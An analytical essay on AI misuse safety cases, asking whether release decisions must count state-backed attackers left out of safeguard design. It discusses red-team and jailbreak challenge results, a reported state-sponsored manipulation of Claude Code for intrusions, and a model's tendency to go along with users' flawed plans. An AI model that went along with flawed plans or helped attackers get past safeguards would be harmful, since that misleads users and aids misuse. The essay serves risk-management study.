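# Must deployment decisions count AI misuse by attackers the safeguards were not built to stop?

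## What does it mean for a safety argument to leave some attackers out?

A company that has built a powerful AI model has to decide whether to release it, to whom and with what protections. One danger it weighs is misuse, in which somebody deliberately uses the model to do serious harm, such as breaking into computer networks or making a biological weapon. To make this harder, developers use misuse safeguards, such as training the model to refuse dangerous requests, running separate programs (classifiers) that scan requests and answers, checking who users are, and banning accounts. They then argue that the risk with these safeguards in place is low enough for release. Developers usually have particular attackers in mind when they write such arguments, and often not the strongest ones.

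In a hypothetical case, a company's safeguards stop amateurs. A graduate with a grudge and a few thousand dollars spends a month trying to get help with a pathogen, keeps losing his accounts, and gives up. A government weapons programme that wants the same help has trained biologists, a supply of identities, and staff who work full time on finding wording that gets past the classifiers. After some weeks, it gets the help. The company never claimed its safeguards would stop a government, and what it wrote about amateurs is still true. But releasing the model made the programme's work easier, and it is fair to ask whether the company should have counted that harm when deciding on the release.

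In a similar case, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, concluded with "high confidence" that a Chinese state-sponsored group had manipulated its Claude Code tool into attempting computer intrusions against about 30 targets around the world, according to Fortune (2025). Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) calls the company's protections "generally effective" and adds that malicious actors continually look for ways around them. Protections that work against most attackers may still fail against the few who have the most to spend.

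### Safety cases, uplift and kinds of attacker

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use in a stated way. Engineers in nuclear power and aviation have long written them, and Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024) proposed in *Safety cases for frontier AI* that AI developers do the same before major decisions. The developer writes the case, an independent party reviews it, and the people who decide on release, such as a board of directors or a regulator, then rely on it.

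Two features of that proposal matter for excluded attackers. A safety case must argue for an outcome, that the system poses no unacceptable risk, so a list of good practices the developer followed does not count as one. The burden of proof is also on the developer, because the reviewer assumes the system is unsafe until the argument shows otherwise. Buhl and colleagues give a sample objective, in which risk becomes unacceptable once the yearly chance of the system causing an event with at least 1,000 deaths reaches one in ten million. This objective applies regardless of who causes the event, so deaths caused by a government count the same as deaths caused by a student.

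Misuse risk depends on the attacker as well as the model. NIST's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), a draft guideline from the US standards agency, traces this risk partly to the motives, resources and constraints of the people who would do harm. Uplift, the extra ability to cause harm that an attacker gains from the model, therefore varies between attackers. The same answer may give a chemistry professor nothing new but help a beginner a great deal, or it may help only the professor, who has the laboratory and training to use it. Residual risk is the risk that remains once all the safeguards are in place, whoever causes it.

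Attackers differ in more than skill. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, proposes describing them by six attributes: technical sophistication, prior knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. Zhang also summarises an older scale from RAND, an American research organisation, which sorts would-be thieves of AI models into five tiers, from amateurs up to top-priority operations by the most capable cyber institutions. The second tier, the professional opportunist, is one person proficient in information security with a few weeks and up to $10,000. A state-backed attacker (a government programme, or a group that works for or with one) will usually score high on all six of Zhang's attributes.

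A safety case covers an attacker if it includes a claim that the safeguards will stop or deter that kind of attacker, and otherwise excludes them. Different developers exclude different attackers, and some of their policies don't name any attackers.

### A worked example

Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025) set out a complete argument of this kind in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*. The team came mainly from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, and the UK government's AI Security Institute. They imagine a developer that runs an AI assistant on its own servers, so users can send it requests but never hold a copy. Tests have shown that, without safeguards, the assistant would give meaningful help towards some large-scale harm. The developer therefore cannot argue that the model is too weak to be dangerous and has to argue that the safeguards reduce the risk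 enough.

The top claim, C0, is that the assistant does not increase risk above a threshold T through a class of pathways X. A pathway is a route to harm, such as writing a computer virus. T is an amount of expected harm, which could be deaths per year or financial damage. Three claims support C0:

- C1: one pathway, Y, is the only way in which the assistant can raise risk in class X above T.
- C2: as long as the safeguards stay in place and the developer follows its procedures, the assistant will not pose risk above T through pathway Y.
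- C3: the safeguards will stay in place for as long as the assistant is on offer.

Almost all the work in the paper goes into C2, which concerns one kind of attacker, the novice. Clymer and colleagues define a novice, or "lone wolf", as an individual with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000 to spend. The novice may have three times the budget of RAND's professional opportunist but none of his skill. They define a misuse attempt as a novice spending more than two weeks trying to cause the harm, so a government programme that tried for two years would not count.

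The developer hires a red team to try to get past the safeguards. Experts draw up a set of harmful requests, and the red team tries to extract answers using any wording, in any order. The developer records how many requests each member gets answered and the hours spent. A separate group measures how long it takes to regain access after a ban, and the developer adds that time to the scores. Testing continues after release. If the forecast risk heads towards T, the developer has a month to repair the safeguards or restrict access. Clymer and colleagues tested whether a month is enough by simulating a sudden failure of all the safeguards. With their example figures, the risk took three months to cross T.

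Several choices here are cautious, but only relative to novices. The red team should be more competent than novices on average, have at least the same resources, and earn large sums for succeeding.

### The uplift formula

Hours spent evading safeguards are not yet a quantity of risk. Clymer and colleagues convert one into the other with a formula for uplift, which they measure as the difference between the risk with the safeguarded assistant and the risk with no assistant:

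$$U = R_{\text{post}} - R_{\text{none}}$$

Each of the two risks has the same form:

$$R = a \cdot D \int_0^\infty p(t)\, f_T(t)\, dt$$

Here *a* is the expected number of attempts, and *D* is the expected damage from a successful attempt. The function *p(t)* is the probability that an attempt succeeds if the attacker puts in time *t*. The distribution *f_T(t)* describes how much time attackers are willing to put in, such as how many would give up after a month and how many would continue for a year. The integral averages the probability of success over all attackers. Suppose, for illustration, that there are 20 attempts a year, that a success kills 1,000 people, and that the average probability of success is 0.1 per cent without the assistant and 0.15 per cent with it. The expected toll is then 20 deaths a year without the assistant and 30 with it, so the uplift is 10 deaths a year.

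The safeguards enter through the curve *p(t)*. Clymer and colleagues start from the curve for an assistant without safeguards and shift it to the right:

$$p_{\text{post}}\left(\tfrac{r}{Q} + E(r)\right) = p_{\text{pre}}\left(\tfrac{r}{Q}\right)$$

A novice who needs answers to *r* requests, and makes *Q* per unit of time, needs time *r/Q* with an unprotected assistant. *E(r)* is the extra time it takes to evade the safeguards, as measured by the red team. If ten weeks with the unprotected assistant would give a novice a 5 per cent chance of success, and evasion adds eight weeks, the novice reaches 5 per cent only after eighteen weeks, by which time many will have given up.

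The printed formula appears to contain an error. Clymer and colleagues define a curve *p_none*, the chance of success when nobody has the assistant, and their prose describes the baseline as the risk in a world without it. But their integral for the baseline, *R_none*, uses *p_pre*, the curve for the unprotected assistant. Taken literally, this would make uplift impossible. Safeguards only add time, and more time never lowers the chance of success, so *p_post* can never exceed *p_pre*. Any assistant would pass, even one with no safeguards. Replacing *p_pre* with *p_none* makes the formula match the text. It also makes the formula consistent with later work such as *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026), whose risk models separate the harm expected without AI from the harm that AI adds.

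Every input to Clymer and colleagues' model describes novices, and most of them would change for a state-backed attacker. The model assumes separate, independent attempts spread evenly over the year, whereas a state might run a single programme for a decade and do more damage if it succeeded. The most important change would be to the distribution of time attackers spend on attempts. In this model safeguards lower risk only by making attackers wait, which deters only those who give up, and salaried staff with a five-year budget would not give up after eighteen weeks. *E(r)* would also change, because a red team chosen to be better than amateurs may be much worse than a state's specialists.

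Uplift to states is not necessarily large. A state with its own weapons scientists may already have a high *p_none*, so the assistant may add little, and NIST notes that bad actors may already have tools that serve them better than an AI model. The formula could represent large or small uplift if somebody supplied the numbers. In *Making safeguard evaluations actionable*, its account of the paper, the AI Security Institute expects that some developers will need to account for other threat models. Clymer and colleagues call theirs a toy model with highly uncertain parameters.

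### Where the excluded attackers go

C0 is about risk and does not mention novices. If the evidence for C2 covers only novices, another part of the argument has to address everyone else. That part is mainly C1, which has two versions.

In the paper's summary, C1 is the claim that the assistant adds to risk in class X only by helping "novice actors" who attempt misuse along pathway Y. That implies the assistant gives no significant help to a government programme along any pathway in the class, including Y. In the full version, C1 is the claim that only Y can take the risk above T, whoever the attacker is. A state that uses another pathway still comes under C1, but a state that uses Y now comes under C2. As worded, C2 covers risk through Y from anyone, although the red team, the willingness to spend time and the number of attempts all concern novices. The summary is the better version because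 it at least makes the claim about stronger attackers easy to see.

Clymer and colleagues list one line of support for C1, expert assessment of the results of dangerous capability tests. That is fair enough for a worked example about safeguards, but it would be thin for a real release, because C1 is a broad inability argument. Writers on safety cases use that term for an argument that a model is too weak to cause the harm, with or without safeguards. Clymer and colleagues say that their developer cannot make one, because the assistant does help along pathway Y, yet C1 makes one for every attacker and every pathway outside the part they studied. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) makes the same sort of claim openly in a cyber example, where the system would give no uplift to "threat actors" using conventional attacks in any realistic setting,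 even without safeguards. That claim covers every kind of attacker, so the developer has to produce evidence about all of them.

Evidence about strong attackers is hard to get. NIST warns that developers may be unable to simulate a malicious actor's resources, time and niche expertise, and that experts may closely guard information about chemical and biological risks. Test results also depend heavily on who takes part. Zhang describes a trial from March 2026 in which novices with access to several leading models answered biosecurity questions about four times as accurately as novices with only an internet search. The trial does not show how much a team of professional virologists would gain. Zhang also reports that Anthropic considered stronger attackers in its tests of Claude Opus 4.6 and could not confidently rule out that the model would help moderately resourced state programmes.

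The argument for C0 needs C1, C2 and C3 all to hold, so it cannot justify more confidence in C0 than the developer has in C1. If experts are 80 per cent sure that states gain little, red-teaming against novices cannot raise confidence in C0 above 80 per cent. Barrett and colleagues examined a fragment of a safety case with seven independent parts and found that 95 per cent confidence in the whole fragment required about 99.3 per cent confidence in each part.

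Excluded attackers also matter for C3. As one reason the safeguards will stay in place, Clymer and colleagues say that no actor outside the developer seems likely to be "motivated and capable of removing safeguards". That claim covers all outside actors, including the excluded attackers, and RAND's scale has its top tiers because some institutions may be both motivated and capable. A thief with a copy of the model can run it without the developer's classifiers and account checks.

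A developer that leaves an attacker out of a safety case is making the factual claim that this attacker adds too little risk to matter. Under the burden of proof that Buhl and colleagues describe, that claim needs evidence like any other. C0 still covers the attacker's harm even if the safety case does not mention the attacker.

### Three meanings of "scope"

Developers seldom put it as a factual claim. More often they call an attacker "out of scope", a phrase with at least three meanings.

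A safety argument can leave attackers out of its test scope, its design scope or its decision scope. The test scope is the set of attackers whom the red team or the trial participants stand in for. The design scope is the set of attackers whom the developer built the safeguards to stop. The AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* separates these two. Under it, developers first state what the safeguards must achieve, preferably naming the threat actors and assumptions, and gather evidence of success in a later step. The decision scope is the set of attackers whose harm the company weighs when it chooses whether to release the model.

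The three sets can differ, as they do in Clymer and colleagues' example. The design scope is novices on pathway Y. The red team is more skilled than novices, so the test scope reaches somewhat further. The decision scope is wider than both because C0 covers all the risk in class X, so C1 has to link the narrower scopes to it.

Reviewers found the same ambiguity in a real safety case. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) reports a six-person team's review of Google DeepMind's argument that its Gemini 2.5 Pro model could not cause severe harm by secretly pursuing its own aims. The top claim was very broad, but DeepMind seems to have meant it to cover only harm from a misaligned model. The reviewers could not tell whether it also covered human misuse combined with such scheming, or whether the safety case had played any part in the decision to deploy.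 They recommend that a reviewer establish early which part of the "risk universe" a safety case covers and which decision it supports.

There are good reasons for a narrow design scope. There may be no affordable safeguard that can stop a determined government, in which case a developer who promised to stop one would be making a false promise. A narrow test scope may also have practical reasons, such as a shortage of people who can imitate a state attacker. Neither kind of reason justifies a narrow decision scope. A developer's inability to stop an attacker explains why that attacker is not among those the safeguards are designed to stop, but it does not reduce the harm the attacker could do, and if anything it makes that harm more likely. To leave that harm out of the decision, a developer also needs to argue that it is too small to matter, that somebody else is responsible for preventing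 it, or that it would happen whether or not the model was released.

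## Which attackers have AI developers left out, and why?

A developer can leave an attacker out through the wording of its capability thresholds, long before anybody writes a safety case. A capability threshold is a level of dangerous model ability that triggers stronger safeguards under the developer's policy, and its definition often describes the person the model would help. If the developer defines the threshold by how much a model helps a science graduate, the safeguards and tests that follow will probably focus on science graduates too.

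Anthropic has named in writing several kinds of attacker that its safeguards are not meant to stop, usually with a reason. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have their own frameworks, which may exclude different attackers or exclude them for different reasons.

### The May 2025 standard

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under a set of protections it called AI Safety Level 3, or ASL-3. The policy behind them, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), opens with a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that "keep risks below acceptable levels". That commitment mentions no type of attacker, but a model reaches the ASL-3 threshold if it can significantly help people with "basic STEM backgrounds" to obtain, produce or deploy chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level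 3 Protections* (2025) gives an undergraduate science degree as an example. Anthropic had not established that Opus 4 crossed the threshold, but applied the protections because it could not rule that out.

Anthropic's ASL-3 deployment standard required safeguards to be "robust to persistent attempts to misuse" the model. The *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) accepts that people could reasonably read this phrase in more than one way. Anthropic set no numerical target because it saw no solid statistics from which to calculate the chance that AI helps somebody build such a weapon. Instead, it set out to identify the "most salient and high-likelihood paths" by which AI could help individuals acquire and use these weapons, and to put significant obstacles in those paths. It counted only the harm that AI adds beyond what attackers could do with the tools of 2023.

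Anthropic then described the attacker it expected as someone who needs dozens of answers over weeks or months and is working on the kind of weapon that the classifiers target, which at first meant only biological weapons. To get that much help, the attacker needs a jailbreak (a way of wording requests that gets past the safeguards) that works on most questions in the field without making the answers much worse. Anthropic called this a highly effective universal jailbreak and built its defences mainly to make such jailbreaks rare.

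The evidence that they are rare came partly from a public challenge, in which Anthropic invited people to get answers to eight questions about chemical weapons from a model protected by an earlier version of the classifiers. Of the 339 people who got past the classifiers on the first question, four answered all eight. Anthropic estimates that these four needed at least 33 hours each, and 50 on average. A graduate working alone in the evenings might well give up before then, but for a state programme, 50 hours is little more than a week's work for one employee. The state would still have to keep its jailbreak secret, since Anthropic says it can often repair a known weakness within one to ten days. The challenge did not test the classifiers that Anthropic later deployed.

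The report openly leaves out threats that need only a short exchange with the model and threats that take a different approach to these weapons from those Anthropic had concentrated on. Anthropic admits that its protection against both is weaker, judges them less likely, and says that its reading of the standard "does not require us to achieve strong assurance" against them. It concedes that a non-expert might get a good plan in a short session and then spend months carrying it out without the model. Anthropic is not confident about how likely that is, and it calls the exclusion provisional.

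Neither exclusion mentions a type of attacker, but the one for short exchanges probably leaves out experts more than beginners. A trained team may need only one good answer to get past a single step, while a beginner needs guidance at every stage.

Anthropic also considered a stricter reading, under which it would have to guard against every path to harm, however unlikely, or make its safeguards completely effective. It argued that the policy's rules for monitoring the safeguards and quickly fixing jailbreaks would make little sense if no attack could succeed. It also argued that the policy calls for measures in proportion to the risk. Extremely restrictive measures, in its view, would have drawbacks that outweighed their benefits and could draw effort away from other safety work.

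Both arguments count against demanding perfect safeguards, but they concern which attackers the safeguards should be built to stop and don't settle which attackers a deployment decision should count. The report partly weighs the attackers whom the safeguards might miss. It lists six further ways around the safeguards, such as finding a private jailbreak, buying one on a black market, abusing an exemption for trusted customers and stealing the model, and judges each of them unlikely. For theft, however, Anthropic claims only that it would be very hard for "the vast majority of attackers", and doesn't establish how hard it would be for the rest.

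Even attackers the safeguards were built to stop may have had an easier route than Anthropic supposed. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes the company's disclosure, in a later Risk Report, that its biological classifiers did not run on traffic through its human feedback platforms from May 2025 to April 2026. Contractors use these platforms to rate the model's answers, and roughly 50,000 people had access. Outside vendors had vetted them, but many of those vendors could not have screened out even attackers with basic training. The list of routes published in May 2025 does not mention contractors. The lapse does not show that anybody misused the model, but a developer can judge other routes unlikely only if it knows what they are.

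### Attackers who steal the model

An attacker can also bypass the safeguards by stealing the model's weights, the trained numbers that make it work. Anthropic dealt with theft in a separate ASL-3 security standard, which excludes a different set of attackers.

The security standard covers activist hackers, criminal groups, terrorist organisations, corporate spies, ordinary employees, and state-sponsored groups that use broad, untargeted techniques. It leaves out state-sponsored programmes that specifically target Anthropic, along with about ten non-state groups that have state-level resources and can invent new kinds of attack. Anthropic's reason, given in an appendix, is that further testing "should confirm" that the model would not meaningfully increase these attackers' ability to do harm. That is a prediction about test results, and the reason would no longer hold if the tests showed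 a meaningful increase.

Until that month, Anthropic's security standard had excluded only those insiders it called "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". Version 2.2, effective 14 May 2025, excluded all employees working under a state's influence and all sophisticated insiders, a term that covers anyone who has access to the systems that process the weights or can request it. Anthropic explained that the ASL-3 danger involves large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and that a universal jailbreak is more likely to cause this than a theft. The few employees able to steal the weights therefore made little difference to the risk.

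The explanation works if the only people to worry about are those with basic science training, because an employee who gives the weights to a foreign government does not also give them to thousands of graduates. The threshold does not cover harm the government itself might do. The decision to exclude state-compromised insiders is therefore no better supported than the earlier decision to define the threshold by what graduates can do.

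### What replaced the standard

Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy on 24 February 2026. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* reports that Anthropic justified the change mainly by the risk of falling behind less careful competitors if it slowed down alone. Under *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the version reached by July, Anthropic still applies what it calls ASL-3 protections to its models, but it has dropped the fixed list of controls for more capable ones. The policy now describes the argument a developer should be able to make at each threshold and which attackers that argument should address.

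For known chemical and biological weapons, a developer should make a strong argument that neither using the product nor stealing the weights will make individuals and "relatively small teams" significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. For novel weapons, the argument should cover attackers in general, including well-staffed and well-funded ones. For models that could automate most AI research, it should also cover users backed by the most powerful states.

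Anthropic addresses these standards to the whole industry and says that it cannot promise to meet them alone. It expects to meet the one for known weapons. For novel weapons, it plans to apply protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to a wider set of uses, "covering the most likely vectors", and to share policy recommendations with governments. The 2026 policy therefore covers more attackers than the 2025 policy did, but Anthropic's commitment to hold back a model until it has the argument is weaker. Anthropic has also promised to publish a Risk Report every three to six months, in which it must discuss the risk that remains after its safeguards and say whether the benefits justify it. This requirement is not limited to particular attackers.

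| Danger | Source and date | Attackers covered | Left out | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse of the released model | Anthropic, May 2025 | People with basic science training who need weeks or months of help | Threats that need only a short exchange, and other approaches to these weapons | Less likely, and complete cover would cost too much |
| Theft by outsiders | Anthropic, May 2025 | Activists, criminals, terrorists, corporate spies, untargeted state attacks | States that target the company, and about ten groups with similar means | The model should add little to their abilities |
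| Theft by insiders | Anthropic, change of May 2025 | Staff without access to systems that process the weights | Staff with such access, and staff working under a state's influence | They are few, and a jailbreak is a likelier route |
| Known weapons, by use or theft | Anthropic, July 2026 | Individuals and relatively small teams | Larger teams and states | None in the policy |
| Novel weapons, by use or theft | Anthropic, July 2026 | Attackers of every kind | Nobody, but Anthropic does not promise to meet the standard alone | One developer cannot make the industry safe |

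### The Mythos 5 finding

Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 (June 2026) describes two configurations of the same model. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the general public with extra classifiers, and gave Mythos 5, which lacks some of those safeguards, only to a small group of vetted partners. The card is the clearest example of how a threshold can leave out an attacker.

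Anthropic judged the model against two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. The lower, CB-1, is the graduate threshold and covers only weapons that already exist. Anthropic treats the model as having reached it. The higher, CB-2, covers novel weapons. A model reaches CB-2 if it can "functionally substitute" for the expertise whose scarcity now limits such work, so that a well-resourced team no longer has to recruit one of a small number of world-leading specialists. Anthropic's example of a well-resourced team is a programme with millions of dollars and recent doctoral graduates from top universities.

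Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 does not cross CB-2, though it called this "a much less clear and obvious judgment" than for earlier models. It also wrote in the same document that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". Both statements can be true, because a model can help a team a great deal without replacing anybody on it. If a weapons programme already employs a leading specialist, a model that cuts months of her team's work to days helps it a lot, even if the model could not replace her and so stays below the threshold.

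The strongest evidence that the model was close to the line came from a planning exercise on a harmless version of the problem. Six biologists with doctorates, each paired with an expert in using language models, had 16 hours to design a way to protect a crop from a hypothetical engineered disease. Three of the biologists specialized in plant disease, and the other three were general microbiologists. Two of the three generalist teams beat every specialist team on both scientific quality and feasibility. Independent graders estimated that such plans would have taken between 40 and 95 working days without AI. This evidence is suggestive at best, because the exercise was small, all six teams had the model, and the time saved was estimated rather than measured.

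Anthropic weighed this against the model's weaknesses. The model recombined published knowledge well but rarely produced ideas that reviewers thought were new. It tended to go along with a user's plan even after detecting flaws in it. Anthropic could not test the model's biological designs in a laboratory. It also argued that models do worse in real work than in tests, and that getting the best out of them takes scientific expertise, skill with language models and, often, repeated attempts.

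These points are reassuring about amateurs, but much less so about a state programme. A state has scientists, can hire people skilled with language models, and has the resources for repeated attempts. Its experts can also tell a promising idea from a bad one, which participants in Anthropic's trials had to do when the model went beyond the published literature. Anthropic's chemical tests support this concern, because the model contributed more when its users knew more.

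Anthropic changed the definition of CB-2 two weeks before it published the card. *CB Threat Models*, a set of notes on the earlier Mythos Preview model, gives the old definition as the ability to "significantly help" attackers, such as moderately resourced teams with expert backing, to make and use weapons that could do far more damage than COVID-19. The current definition replaces significant help with the ability to substitute for scarce experts, and it covers weapons with effects comparable to those of COVID-19 as well as worse ones. Anthropic (2026) said that the revision would "better track the threat model of concern".

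The new definition requires more help from the model but less damage from the weapon, so it is not simply a weaker test. The change still matters a good deal for excluded attackers, because under the old wording, a finding of significant uplift to well-resourced attackers would have nearly amounted to a finding that the model had crossed the threshold, unless Anthropic could show that those weapons would do less damage than the definition required.

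Anthropic included states in its account of the risk. It wrote that a determined and highly sophisticated state attacker could have "a significant chance" of reaching the model's unprotected biological abilities, for instance by stealing the weights. It did not currently believe that such attackers were making this a priority, or that the risk of such access was higher than for other models on the market. It judged the catastrophic risk from novel weapons to be low but higher than for any earlier model, "with significant uncertainty". It gave no figure for the share of that risk that came from states, so readers cannot tell how much that share affected the release decision.

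Crossing the CB-2 threshold might not have changed the safeguards much. Anthropic says in a later post that it launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked, which resembles its plan for a model past CB-2. The argument Anthropic had to make would have changed more. Past CB-2, its policy recommends making a strong case that attackers of any kind will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe through use or theft of the model, and Anthropic has to say in its Risk Reports whether it meets that standard. That case would be hard to make while conceding that a determined state could have a significant chance of getting the model. Anthropic again placed the successor, Mythos 5.1, below CB-2, with "some uncertainty".

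### Four reasons for an exclusion

In these documents Anthropic gives, or comes close to giving, four reasons for leaving an attacker out: he is unlikely to try, he would gain little from the model, the developer cannot stop him, or stopping him is someone else's job. Any of these might excuse a developer from building a safeguard against him, but the developer needs further justification to leave the harm he could cause out of the release decision.

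#### The attacker is unlikely to try

A low chance of an attempt justifies excluding an attacker only if it is low enough to offset the damage a success would do. In the previous section's example, the assistant added 10 expected deaths a year across 20 novice attempts. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a state programme has a 2 per cent chance of making an attempt each year, that the assistant raises its chance of success by five percentage points, and that a success kills a million people. The assistant then adds 1,000 expected deaths a year, a hundred times the novices' figure, even though no state tries in most years.

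The developer also has to know something about the attacker's intentions, which is hard for a private company. Anthropic's statement that states were not prioritising access to its model applied to June 2026, and states could change their priorities without the company noticing. Its later post on biology safeguards cites the US intelligence agencies' assessment that several states probably maintain offensive biological and chemical weapons programmes, and adds that access to frontier models could speed these up. A state-sponsored group had already used Claude Code for espionage, so at least one government has shown an interest in Anthropic's products.

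#### The attacker gains little

A developer that relies on this has to test the model with people as capable as the attacker, and compare their results with what they could do using their existing tools. Trials with novices cannot settle the question. Testers also have to try hard to get the best performance from the model, since the attacker will.

A developer has good reason to leave out attackers the model would not help, if the evidence supports that judgment, because a harm the model does not increase is no argument against releasing it. But the developer has to check the judgment again for each new model. In May 2025 Anthropic expected tests to confirm that Opus 4 would add little to what states could do. Thirteen months later it reported that a much more capable model gave significant uplift to well-resourced attackers. The exclusion therefore can't simply be carried over to the newer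 model, though the later finding does not show that the expectation was wrong for Opus 4.

A developer's choice of question can also hide how much a model helps some attackers. In summarising its assessment of Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic describes the uplift as limited for attackers "who otherwise lack the ability to develop such weapons". A government with working weapons scientists is not in that group, so the finding doesn't show how much the model would help it.

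#### The developer cannot stop the attacker

Here the developer would have to show that no choice open to it, including releasing the product more narrowly or not at all, would change the harm. That is much harder than showing that no safeguard would work. If a state gets help by using the public product, the release gave it that opportunity, which the company could have withheld.

Theft is different because the weights sit on the company's computers whether or not it releases the model, so a state could steal them even if the company never sold access. A developer can therefore fairly leave part of the theft risk out of the release decision, if it counted that part when it decided to train and keep the model. It still has to count any risk the release adds. A wider release can put the model in partners' data centres, and Anthropic requires those partners to match its security controls. A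 successful release may also attract attackers who had ignored the company before.

#### Stopping the attacker is somebody else's job

The last reason holds only if a particular body has accepted the task, has the legal power and information to carry it out, and is doing so. Anthropic does not explicitly give this reason for states that misuse its models, but parts of its 2026 policy suggest it. The company plans to identify the most worrying routes to novel weapons, write recommendations for detecting them early and responding, and give these to policymakers. A policymaker who receives a recommendation has not agreed to act on it. If a government has agreed, the developer can subtract the harm that the government's measures prevent, but the remaining harm is still part of the risk of releasing the model.

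## Does a limit on total risk require counting excluded attackers?

A developer deciding whether a model is safe enough to release needs a rule for how much risk is too much. Risk managers call this rule an acceptance criterion, and it is often a number, such as the yearly chance of a disaster or the expected number of deaths per year. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual order of work, in which an organisation sets its criteria at the planning stage, analyses the risks, and then compares the two. An organisation that set its criteria last could choose ones that its results already met.

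Some criteria limit the total risk from an activity, such as running a chemical works or offering a model to the public. Others limit the risk from one hazard or pathway within it, such as leaks from a particular tank or novices making a known virus. A developer that excludes state-backed attackers from its estimate and then applies a limit on total risk is comparing only part of the risk with a limit meant for all of it.

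### The limits regulators use

*Reducing Risks, Protecting People*, published in 2001 by the UK's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), sorts risks into three zones. Risks in the top zone are unacceptable, those in the middle are tolerable if the operator keeps reducing them, and those at the bottom are broadly acceptable. A risk to an individual falls in the bottom zone if the yearly chance of death is below about 1 in 1,000,000. It falls in the top zone if that chance is above 1 in 1,000 for workers, or above 1 in 10,000 for members of the public who have the risk imposed on them.

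Limits on the risk to each person don't stop many people from dying at once. TU Delft's *Safety Standards*, a chapter of a Dutch engineering textbook, gives the example of a car with a 1 in 100,000 chance each year of killing somebody through a technical fault. If the maker sells 1,000 cars, the country can expect one death in a hundred years, but if it sells ten million, the country can expect 100 deaths a year, although each car is as safe as before. Regulators therefore add a limit on societal risk, the chance that one event kills many people.

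HSE proposes that an accident killing 50 people or more is intolerable if its estimated chance is above 1 in 5,000 a year. The limit applies to a "single major industrial activity", meaning one whose risk is assessed as a whole, such as all the chemical units that one company controls within one site boundary. Suppose a site has ten tanks, each with a 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of an explosion that kills 50 people. Each tank would be within the limit if assessed alone, but the site has a yearly chance of about 1 in 1,000, five times the limit.

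The Dutch limit takes the form of a line on a graph of frequency against deaths:

$$P(N \ge n) \le \frac{10^{-3}}{n^2}$$

The left side is the yearly chance that an accident at one facility kills *n* people or more. Because the formula squares *n*, the limit is a hundred times lower for accidents that kill ten times as many people. For 50 or more deaths, the limit is 4 in 10 million a year, which is 500 times stricter than HSE's figure. For 1,000 or more, it is one in a billion a year, a hundred times stricter than the sample objective that Buhl and colleagues suggested for AI.

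Neither regulator lets its number alone decide whether a risk is acceptable. HSE calls its limits guidelines to interpret with common sense, and it took the 50-death figure from a risk at industrial plants on Canvey Island that ministers had judged just tolerable. HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, written for sites that hold dangerous substances, sets out a policy of not enforcing reductions in risks that are purely societal. Dutch authorities may approve a facility above the line if they give reasons, and they must justify the risk even when it is below the line.

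Both limits were also designed for industrial accidents, so they can't settle whether misuse by a hostile government counts, but they are useful examples of where to draw the boundary. Both regulators draw it around a facility or site and consider everything that might go wrong there, including accidents the operator has no good defence against. HSE justifies an upper limit by saying that everyone has a right to a certain level of protection. An operator's inability to control a hazard doesn't exempt that hazard from the limit. If the risk is above the limit and no further control measure can reduce it, HSE treats it as unacceptable whatever the benefits, unless there are exceptional reasons.

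#### A precedent for leaving things out

Some European regulators leave less probable accidents out of their analysis. *New Safety Standards for Coastal Flood Defences in the Netherlands*, by Jonkman, Jongejan and colleagues, reports that some countries, such as the UK and the Netherlands, consider a wide range of accidents and their probabilities. Others, such as Germany, judge a plant by reference scenarios, as France did before an accident in Toulouse. *Acceptance criteria in Denmark and the EU*, published by Denmark's environmental regulator, the Danish EPA, explains that a regulator using reference scenarios picks the "worst credible accident" and drops less probable events. The Danish EPA (2009) recommended that acceptance criteria consider all accident possibilities.

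This is probably the best industrial precedent for an exclusion, but it gives little help to a developer whose reference attacker is a novice. The method works because protection against the worst credible accident should also be enough for smaller ones, whereas protection against a graduate with a few thousand dollars isn't enough against a government laboratory. To copy the method, the developer would have to start from the worst credible attacker and could exclude only less credible ones. State programmes that already exist would be hard to exclude on those grounds.

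### A worked sum

The following numbers are invented. A developer wants to release a model and has accepted a limit of 5 expected deaths a year from misuse that the release makes possible. Without safeguards, novices would cause 10 deaths a year with the model's help. The safeguards reduce this to 0.5. State-backed attackers can get past the safeguards, so they would cause 6 deaths a year with the model's help either way.

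| Expected deaths a year added by the release | No safeguards | Actual safeguards | Perfect safeguards against novices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novices | 10 | 0.5 | 0 |
| State-backed attackers | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Total | 16 | 6.5 | 6 |
| Limit | 5 | 5 | 5 |

If the safety case covers only novices, the developer reports a risk of 0.5, a tenth of the limit of 5. The total risk from all attackers is 6.5, which is over the limit. Better safeguards against novices can't bring the total under the limit, since even perfect ones would leave a risk of 6.

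The exclusion would be harmless if the excluded part were small enough to fit in the room the covered part leaves. With *L* for the limit, that condition is:

$$R_{\text{excluded}} \le L - R_{\text{covered}} = 5 - 0.5 = 4.5$$

A developer that excludes state-backed attackers therefore assumes, even if it doesn't say so, that they add no more than 4.5 deaths a year.

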